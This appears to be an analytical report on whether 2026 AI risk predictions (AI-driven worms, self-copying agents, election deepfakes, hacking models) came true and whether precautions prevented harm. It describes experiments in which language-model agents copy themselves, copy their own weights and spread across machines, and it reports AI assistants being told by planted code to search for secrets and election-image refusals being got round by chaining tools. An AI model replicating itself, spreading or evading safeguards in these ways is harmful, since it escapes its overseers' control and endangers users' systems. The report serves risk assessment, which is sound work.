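The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When it captured a machine that had one, it installed a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model. Each new infection therefore cost the attacker nothing. The worm had no account with an AI company, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account, as it could have with any copy of Auto-GPT.

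Earlier researchers had considered models of this size too weak for such work. The Toronto team thought small models could reason well enough but lacked knowledge, so they built a program around the model that supplied technical information when needed. The worm then used published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch, so many would still be vulnerable to a worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its announcement.

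The experiment is much weaker evidence about how the worm would do on other networks. Every machine in the test had a planted weakness, so the results show how well the worm used weaknesses but not how often it would find one. If only one machine in 50 had a weakness it could use, the worm would have to examine about 80 machines for each new infection, compared with fewer than two in the test, even at the test's success rate of 61.8%. That rate is generous, because many copies of the worm had a week to keep trying the same few machines.

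The researchers also chose not to give the worm any means of hiding. A criminal might add some, but the result doesn't show whether the worm could survive on a monitored network. O'Reilly, the security expert Landymore quotes, said of Palisade's experiment that such test environments are often "like soft jelly" and that even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome look far less scary.

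The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which means the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 38 hours if the growth was steady. At that rate a worm would take about four weeks to reach 200,000 machines. In 2017 WannaCry, a conventional worm, infected hundreds of thousands within days. This comparison is rough because the Toronto worm may have spread faster at first and slowed down as it ran out of targets, but defenders would probably have much longer to react than they had with WannaCry.

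### Anthropic's forecast for cheap devices

The Toronto worm needed at least some machines with a good graphics processor. In a study dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic examined whether a worm could work without such machines. Besides the hardware test described earlier, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held part of it.

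The arrangement worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a 500-word page would take almost half an hour. A model that fits on one cheap computer is faster but much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a computer with 4 GB of memory, the same as each TV box, and gave it control of three household devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one informal trial of one small model, but the tasks a worm must perform are much harder than controlling lights.

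In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the experiment to complete every step. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the worm using GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

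This test was much easier than Toronto's in two respects. The worm did not have to break in, because the devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2, the model in charge of the copying, also never copied itself; it ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. The researchers also did not combine their experiments by having a model on TV boxes spread to more TV boxes. Saxton quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

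Zhou and Freeman nevertheless forecast that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. According to Huxiu, the projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. The researchers fitted a line through the scores of open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, found a gain of about 13.7 points a year, and extended the line to GLM-5.2's score. The line fitted past scores closely, but if the best small model scores only 3.4 points below it, small models will catch up about three months later than forecast.

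It is also unclear what would settle the forecast. By 31 December a small model might reach GLM-5.2's score on the index, which measures general ability, but lack the skill at replication needed to pass the eight-machine test. The forecast would then be right about the score without the model having the capability that worried people. Somebody would have to run the test again with the new model to find out whether it can replicate.

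News coverage did not always include these conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that Anthropic "expects this gap to close by the end of this year", but did not mention there that this depended on past trends continuing. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) did say near the top that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

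Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was the study's most quoted critic. He objected that Anthropic's own test software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines were unlocked. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still had not shown what was claimed in the headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

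Kurtzer was right that this experiment involved no real break-in and that the directing model did not replicate. But his criticism does not show that AI worms are impossible, because the Toronto worm did break into machines and run its own model on them. The complaint that researchers told the programs to spread matters less for worms than for rogue agents, because a criminal who released a worm would also tell it to spread.

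The study's own figures suggest that a worm of this kind would spread slowly. According to Huxiu, the researchers estimated that the nine-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on one new device, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. If the number of infected devices doubled every four days, going from one device to a million would take 80 days. The worm would also gain little computing power as it spread. Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have had about as much capacity for running models as 40 H100 data-centre chips.

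Kimwolf also shows that criminals can already take over millions of cheap devices without an AI worm. A model would let a worm deal with unfamiliar devices, for which an ordinary program needs new code. The worm might also get better at this over time. When the small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Such a worm would have no central point to switch off, and many owners never update their TV boxes, so it could be very hard to eradicate even if it took months to spread.

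### Why no outbreak had followed

Laboratory worms lacked a rare kind of exploit (a method of using a software flaw to break in) that the worst real worms had. John Halstead and Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit research centre, examined past attacks in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) and concluded that this kind of exploit is the main obstacle. An "elite exploit", as they call it, works on widely used software, spreads without any action by the user and lets the attacker run programs on the victim's computer with high privileges. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than any other part of making a worm, in many cases at least ten times as hard.

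The best evidence for this comes from the leak of several such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. The worms followed the leak so quickly that the people who made them must already have had everything else they needed.

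Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that with modest changes to the code, either worm might have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. A forecaster who looked only at the damage from past worms would therefore probably underestimate how much the next one could do.

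From 1998 to 2005, lone hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would release worms again if AI made it easy. This is plausible, but the evidence is 20 years old, and motives may have changed. A criminal who wants ransom money has good reason to pick victims who can pay, instead of starting an outbreak that brings in police from dozens of countries. The 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools doesn't show whether lone hackers would still release worms, since Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, which both used those tools.

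The shortage of elite exploits helps explain why the laboratory worms worked as they did. An ordinary worm with one such exploit can use it on every vulnerable machine in seconds, without studying each one. The Toronto worm had no such exploit, so it needed a language model to look for an ordinary weakness in each machine, such as a poor configuration. Studying each machine made it slow. A worm of this type could get around the obstacle that Halstead and Righetti describe if ordinary weaknesses are common enough in real networks, but experiments on machines with planted weaknesses cannot show how common they are.

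Model size, which security experts mentioned to Live Science, is another obstacle. WannaCry's program was less than 4 megabytes. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times as much. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, WannaCry would transfer in about a third of a second and the model in 18 minutes. The Toronto design reduces the problem because only machines with graphics processors need the model.

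AI could also lead to a major outbreak if someone used a model to develop an elite exploit and then put it into an ordinary worm. The worm would not contain or query a model, so it would not be an AI worm in the usual sense, but it could do more damage than one. Halstead and Righetti are concerned with this possibility. Someone who predicts "an AI worm outbreak by 2028" should say whether such a worm would count.

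Cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, known as superforecasters, estimated the danger in a survey conducted between July 2025 and January 2026. They compared a world in which AI had stopped improving with one in which the best models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

| Question about 2026 | Change if AI gave hackers this ability |
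|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack that costs $10 billion or more | Roughly tripled |
| Expected total damage from data-destroying worms | Rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. With 17, the median is the ninth-highest answer, so replacing a couple of respondents could have changed it noticeably. The respondents also disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable middling hackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the numbers as rough guides to the order of magnitude.

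The absence of AI-driven worms in 2026 would be weak evidence about whether these estimates were right, because each estimate assumed a scenario that did not happen. One assumed that AI would stop improving, and the other assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would find that hackers could already make elite exploits with AI.

Among the respondents, the median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working exploits. Halstead and Righetti now say that both dates "appear conservative". They do not think AI has reached the threshold yet, because the public has had no access to a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would reach it. If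 such a model appears before 2029, even the superforecasters may have predicted this capability too late, although people who expected an outbreak by 2026 overestimated the harm.

### Shai-Hulud and the search for a real case

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread in the wild in September 2025. It infected packages on npm, a public library of code that programmers use in their own software. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm looked for passwords and access keys on the computer. If it found keys that let the programmer publish packages, it used them to publish infected versions of those packages. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, and another wave followed in November.

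Shai-Hulud spread by following fixed instructions and did not use a language model to choose its targets or write its attacks. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had used a language model to write part of the code. Even if they had, the worm would not match predictions of AI worms, which were that AI would do the spreading.

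The Shai-Hulud case counts against relying too heavily on elite exploits as an explanation. The worm needed none, because it had stolen keys and programmers install one another's code all the time. It could spread only among people who published packages, so it had far fewer possible victims than WannaCry. But a worm that could reason about what it found might make better use of the same kind of trust. A few weeks before Shai-Hulud, attackers had hidden code in Nx, a popular programming tool, that told AI assistants on victims' computers to search for secrets. Attackers had used AI on victims' machines and released a self-spreading worm, but had not combined the two.

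The nearest real event to an AI-driven worm in 2026 was an intrusion at Hugging Face, probably the same one that involved OpenAI's escaped models. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, says an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, with tens of thousands of automated actions. Nothing in that account suggests that the agents copied themselves from one victim to the next.

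| Case | Did a language model direct the spreading? | Did it spread in the wild? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | No | Yes |
| Morris II, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's test worm, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | AI agents directed the attack, but no known copying | No |

A real AI worm would have a "yes" in both columns. The absence of a known case is strong evidence that no large outbreak has happened, because hospitals and companies would notice if thousands of their computers stopped working. It is weaker evidence that no AI worm has ever spread, because a small one could look like ordinary malware, particularly if it used a model on another computer and left only a short program on each victim's machine. Investigators would then have to find its messages to the model to identify it as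 an AI worm.

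## Whether the warnings prevented the harm

A prediction of harm can fail because people acted on it. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the spring floods and the town reinforces it, the dam holds, and a visitor who sees only the intact dam may think the engineer was wrong. Precautions prompted by warnings may also explain some of the years in which predicted AI dangers did not appear. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim this, including an engineer who warned about a sound dam, so the claim needs separate evidence.

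### How to test the claim

A precaution worked if things would have gone worse without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can look for similar places, periods or AI models that lacked the precaution. If the precaution prevented harm, more harm should have happened in those cases. If the harm there was no greater, either something else prevented the harm or it would not have happened anyway.

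Comparing places that took precautions with places that did not can be misleading. People tend to take precautions first where they expect trouble, which can make a useful precaution look useless. Places that took no precautions may also be protected, since a company that repairs its software for one country will usually send the repair to all its customers.

Prevention is especially hard to detect when the harm is rare. Suppose 16 American states pass laws against election deepfakes, and the laws halve the number of harmful fakes. If each state would otherwise average one fake per election, the 16 states would have about 8 instead of 16, and a count that low would occur only about 2% of the time without the laws. If each state would otherwise average one fake in ten elections, the 16 states would have a 20% chance of seeing no fakes without the laws and a 45% chance with them, so an election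 without fakes would be only weak evidence that the laws worked.

The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer bug is a well-known example of the problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and people feared that computers would fail when 99 turned to 00. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the bug, and only minor faults followed. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending necessary.

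John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the alarm beforehand, looked at countries that had prepared much less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, but neither had serious failures. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. Other critics pointed to South Korea and Russia, according to *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* in The Conversation.

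The Senate committee said that less prepared countries may have done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and that they could learn from countries that had started earlier. It also said that many organisations set their computer clocks back, and that official figures were unreliable because 32 countries reported no incidents although news services had found many there. If the committee is right, Quiggin's comparison countries had some protection too, and comparing them with the United States understates what the repairs achieved.

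Testing the hazard itself avoids some of these difficulties. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips inside other equipment to fail. After tests in late 1999, the estimate was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. There had been very little harm to prevent in those chips, whatever the repairs achieved elsewhere. Even so, people who had taken sides mostly kept their views. Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when the date passed quietly.

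### The nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then published larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
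| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 |

Withholding the full-size GPT-2 could work only as long as nobody else published a similar model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had released a full-size version. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, put their own full-size version online. This gave anyone access to something close to the withheld capability more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

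In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found nobody doing so. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and two months is a short time to look. Still, if the delay had been preventing a large amount of fake news, some of it should have appeared once the copy was online, or in the years after the full release. Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale voter persuasion that followed.

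The ratings also suggest that the last months of the delay achieved little. Text from the full model scored 0.19 points higher than text from the version released in August. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model.

The fear had some basis. In one Cornell test, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although some of the readers saw samples that a person had selected. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Still, hardly anybody seems to have used this capability.

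A delay can also give people time to build defences. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 100 came from a machine, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as a way to create examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

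By 2026 the misuse OpenAI had feared was real, though modest in scale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at a rate of about six a month. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of them.

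The operation did better than a similar earlier campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that the earlier campaign had reached a meaningful audience. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, gives AI part of the credit. He says ChatGPT helped the operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have found much harder a few years earlier.

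If editors decide what to publish partly by how well it reads, AI can help influence campaigns with distribution by improving their writing. OpenAI found that campaigns which placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. However, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that operators could generate content but still had trouble getting it in front of people credibly.

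The 2019 delay in releasing GPT-2 explains almost none of the years without such operations, because the model was public during nearly all of them. Keeping later models on company servers may have helped. OpenAI could close the Iranian accounts, but it could not have stopped someone from running GPT-2 at home. However, the articles had been appearing for more than a year by then, and OpenAI can investigate only its own users. To find out whether closing accounts reduces propaganda or just moves it to other models, researchers would need to count similar operations that use open-weight models and track whether the people behind closed accounts start again elsewhere.

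### The election precautions of 2024

Governments and companies took many more precautions before the 2024 American election, several in direct response to the warnings. Tuquero (2024) described most of these precautions for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024.

| Precaution | What it did | Main gap |
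|---|---|---|
| State laws | Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, many of which required disclaimers close to an election | A labelled fake can still mislead |
| Robocall ban | The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls | It covered only phone calls |
| Munich accord | Companies promised to help detect and respond to deceptive AI election content | It was voluntary |
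| Chatbot refusals | OpenAI stopped users from generating images of real people | People could use other tools |

Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that bans, deepfake detection and public awareness had all mattered. The US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center said the obstacles facing foreign propagandists included restrictions on AI tools, avoiding detection and reaching the right audience. Both are informed opinions, but neither is a comparison of outcomes with and without the precautions.

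The robocall ban at least allows a comparison over time. The fake Biden call went out in January 2024, the ban followed within weeks, and nobody repeated the call on a similar scale. The time and money required can't have deterred imitators, since the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1. Fear of punishment may have, since Kramer, the consultant behind the call, faced 13 felony charges as well as the fine. But if such calls are rare anyway, one famous case before the ban and none after it would be unsurprising. Older laws against deceptive calls might also have discouraged imitators even without the ban.

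In the month before the election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates. If one request in 1,000 would otherwise have led to a deceptive fake in circulation, the refusals prevented about 250 fakes, about seven times the 35 deceptive items that Kapoor and Narayanan found worldwide. If the proportion was one in 100,000, they prevented two or three. Nobody knows the true proportion, and some people whose requests were rejected could have made their fakes with other tools. *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests.

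### What the 2026 tests add

If refusals kept the 2024 election safe, an election with weak refusals should have gone worse. The Brennan Center's tests of AI tools between February and August 2026 showed that refusals were still weak. Ahmed reports that every tool asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced something convincing. The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, also found that the election safeguards of six popular models were easy to get around.

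Some refusals were only partial. When testers asked the video company Runway's tool to show somebody tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo, but a faster version removed it on request.

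The safeguards worked much better for text. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines or mass voter fraud, even when the testers pressed them, though they made some factual errors. Altman had worried about persuasion in private conversation, and a chatbot that endorsed such claims could have repeated them to a very large number of users. The tests did not measure how many voters would have believed such a chatbot.

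The 2026 results are not directly comparable with the 41% figure from 2024, because they count a tool as having made a fake even if it did so on only one prompt in ten. The Brennan Center's October retest is a better guide to the trend, since it repeated the spring's image prompts. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of the companies. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. A new California law requires digital labels in AI-generated images, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most chatbots do not look for them.

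The midterms took place with unreliable safeguards and far more AI advertising than in 2024, but without clear signs of widespread harm. That is evidence against giving refusals much credit for the lack of harm in 2024, and it supports the view that voters are hard to sway. The evidence is not decisive, because a campaign that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on an ad doesn't depend on a free chatbot. Refusals are more likely to stop anonymous fakes about voting itself, such as the invented memo. Counts of campaign ads leave out these fakes, so it would be more useful to compare how many of them circulated in 2024 and 2026.

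Researchers could use a change at OpenAI to test refusals more directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now turned requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its images and offers a public tool that looks for it. Researchers could collect realistic fakes about voting from before and after the change and check how many came from OpenAI. If that number fell and other companies' tools did not make up the difference, the change probably prevented some fakes. If it fell but the total stayed the same, people had switched tools. The sample might be small because the announcement came only two weeks before the vote. Researchers would also need to allow for the usual rise in fakes as an election approaches.

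The precautions taken in 2024 may have reduced the number of fakes, and fear of punishment may have discouraged another fake presidential call. There is little evidence so far that the precautions prevented wider disruption of the election.

### Hacking tools that few people have

Advanced hacking ability was much scarcer in April 2026 than image generators were in 2024, when anyone could get one. That month, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

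A restriction of this kind is more likely to work when few developers have the capability. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping it from attackers for a year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that no attacker gets it that year is then 74% with six developers and 36% with 20. About six groups are known to have replicated GPT-2 within half a year, and one public copy was enough to end that precaution.

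There is also better evidence that attackers would use such a capability. Exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, and attackers used them in WannaCry within a month and in NotPetya within three. The comparison is rough, but this is much closer to harm following the loss of a precaution than anything in the history of GPT-2. It is still a single case, and those exploits were ready to use, whereas somebody with access to Mythos would first have to find and develop new ones.

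The head start was probably short. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was less clear. Rivals that kept pace with the trend would have reached the same level by about November. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. From then on, the precaution depended on those safeguards as well as on limited access.

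Even two months can help if defenders use them to repair software. OpenAI has a similar programme that gives verified defenders access to its strongest models for security work, and has offered this access free to registered makers of voting machines. But a repair protects only people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw on machines that haven't been updated. The benefit therefore depends on how many flaws the model finds and how quickly users update.

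Of the precautions considered here, the Mythos restriction most plausibly prevented harm, but its effect hasn't been measured. To measure it, researchers would need a list of the flaws that Glasswing participants fixed, with dates, and a record of which ones attackers later tried to use. They could then compare the participants' software with similar software outside the programme. Large companies with good security may have been more likely to take part, so the comparison should also cover the months before April. The GovAI researchers doubt that ordinary hackers can make elite exploits yet, which is consistent with the case for restriction but doesn't show that anyone was about to attack.

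The main precaution against self-copying agents is keeping a model's weights private, and only some models have this protection. In Palisade's tests, only the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, so the precaution does block one route to replication. But no Qwen agent is known to have spread outside a test, and with no outbreak among open or closed models, secrecy can't explain why none has happened so far. If open-weight agents later begin to spread and closed models don't, secrecy might explain the difference. To make that comparison, investigators would have to identify which model each captured agent was running, and AI companies would have to disclose attempts to steal their weights, including failed ones.

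## Whether overestimates were as common as underestimates

The warnings about elections, self-copying agents and worms became famous partly because they did not come true on time, so they can't show whether people usually expect too much danger from AI or too little. Answering that requires forecasts that were recorded in advance, with numbers or dates, and scored whether or not they came true. Several surveys since 2022 meet this standard, and forecasters underestimated AI on most of the questions they got clearly wrong. But nearly all the scored questions are about what AI can do rather than about harm.

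### The bias from counting too soon

Suppose 100 people each predict the year in which AI will first be able to do something dangerous, and the true answer is 2030. Forty-six name an earlier year, eight name 2030, and 46 name a later year. The group is unbiased, but it will look alarmist for years because only the predictions that were too early can be proven wrong before 2030.

| Date of the count | Overestimates | Right year | Underestimates | Unresolved |
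|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| End of 2029 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| End of 2030 | 46 | 8 | 46 | 0 |

Until the event happens, the only forecasts anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of those are overestimates. At the end of 2029, a critic could truthfully say that every forecast tested so far had been too alarmist. By the end of 2030, the event has happened, and overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

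The count can also change suddenly. Suppose 20 of the 100 people named years before 2027, eight named 2027, and 72 named later years. If the capability has not arrived by the start of 2027, the tally is 20 overestimates and no underestimates. If it then arrives that year, the tally becomes 20 overestimates and 72 underestimates.

A list of milestones that AI has already reached contains too many underestimates, just as a list of passed deadlines contains too many overestimates, because both leave out forecasts that are still open. Suppose researchers ask when AI will reach each of ten milestones and publish the results as soon as it reaches two of them. Those two probably came sooner than expected, since any that are running late have not been reached yet.

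Questions about a fixed date avoid both problems. If people predict in January what score the best model will have on a test by 31 December, a forecast can be too high or too low, and either error can be seen on that day.

### Alarms and reassurances that nobody scores

A vague reassurance is as hard to score as a warning that something "could" happen. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites this conclusion in support of a similar one. The commission began its sentence with "At this time", so it made no forecast about the next few years that later events could prove wrong.

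Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access, had the same weakness. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought, on gut feeling, that the announcement "smells overhyped", which no test result could settle. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* responded to the accusation of having been too alarmist about the model by saying "I'm 50/50 on that". But that probability is of little use because nobody has defined what counts as overstating.

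Forecasters who grade their own predictions still have to decide how generously to score them. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It scored this as a hit because the model Kimi K3 had ranked first on one leaderboard for web development, but noted that this was not overall supremacy. It gave a "partial" to its prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. A partial score could mean that the forecasters expected too much or that there was not enough evidence yet, so it can't be counted as an overestimate or an underestimate.

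### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

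AI did much better than participants had expected. Language models beat the participants' forecasts on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long passages). In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Averaged across the four results, the probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

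How much trust superforecasters should lose for this depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts gave the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts almost completely on AI progress. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably lies behind all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the experts gave it only about two and a half times the probability, and trust in the experts should rise from 50% to about 72%. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably closer to 72%.

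The same forecasters expected too much progress in two climate technologies, so their results on AI do not come from a general habit of expecting too little change. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 times as much as the machines actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much.

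A second survey, by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, covered a shorter period and a very different group. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it collected forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports 421 respondents, though every question was optional. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

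This group of worried respondents did not consistently overestimate AI progress. On five benchmarks, their median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition problems. The best score was 35% at the time of the survey. Respondents expected 62% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 82%.

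The errors are easier to compare as a share of the expected gain. On Cybench, models gained 47 percentage points, 74% more than the 27 the forecast implied. If the gains came at a steady pace, models reached the forecast level about five months early. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the gain was 35% larger than expected. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, respondents expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. The forecast missed by only 7.1 points, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7%, so models made only a little over half the expected gain.

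OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, and the organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks after it opened. Some respondents therefore started from an older SWE-bench score of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts, yet the median forecast was still too high. Several respondents had reasoned that laboratories would train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly through the middle of the range.

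The explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their answers also suggest why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some respondents thought the problems were hard and did not project the existing trend forward. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group may have misjudged what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

The scores are minimum estimates because a model's result can count only after someone tests it, and this makes overestimates look a little more common than they were. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thought rival models might have done better if tested.

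The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and most of the error comes from the weapons question. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

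OpenAI assigns these ratings, so respondents were partly predicting the company's decisions. But Epoch AI attributes most of the error on weapons to respondents underestimating the models. Many had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees that models have not done so. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 probably met that condition.

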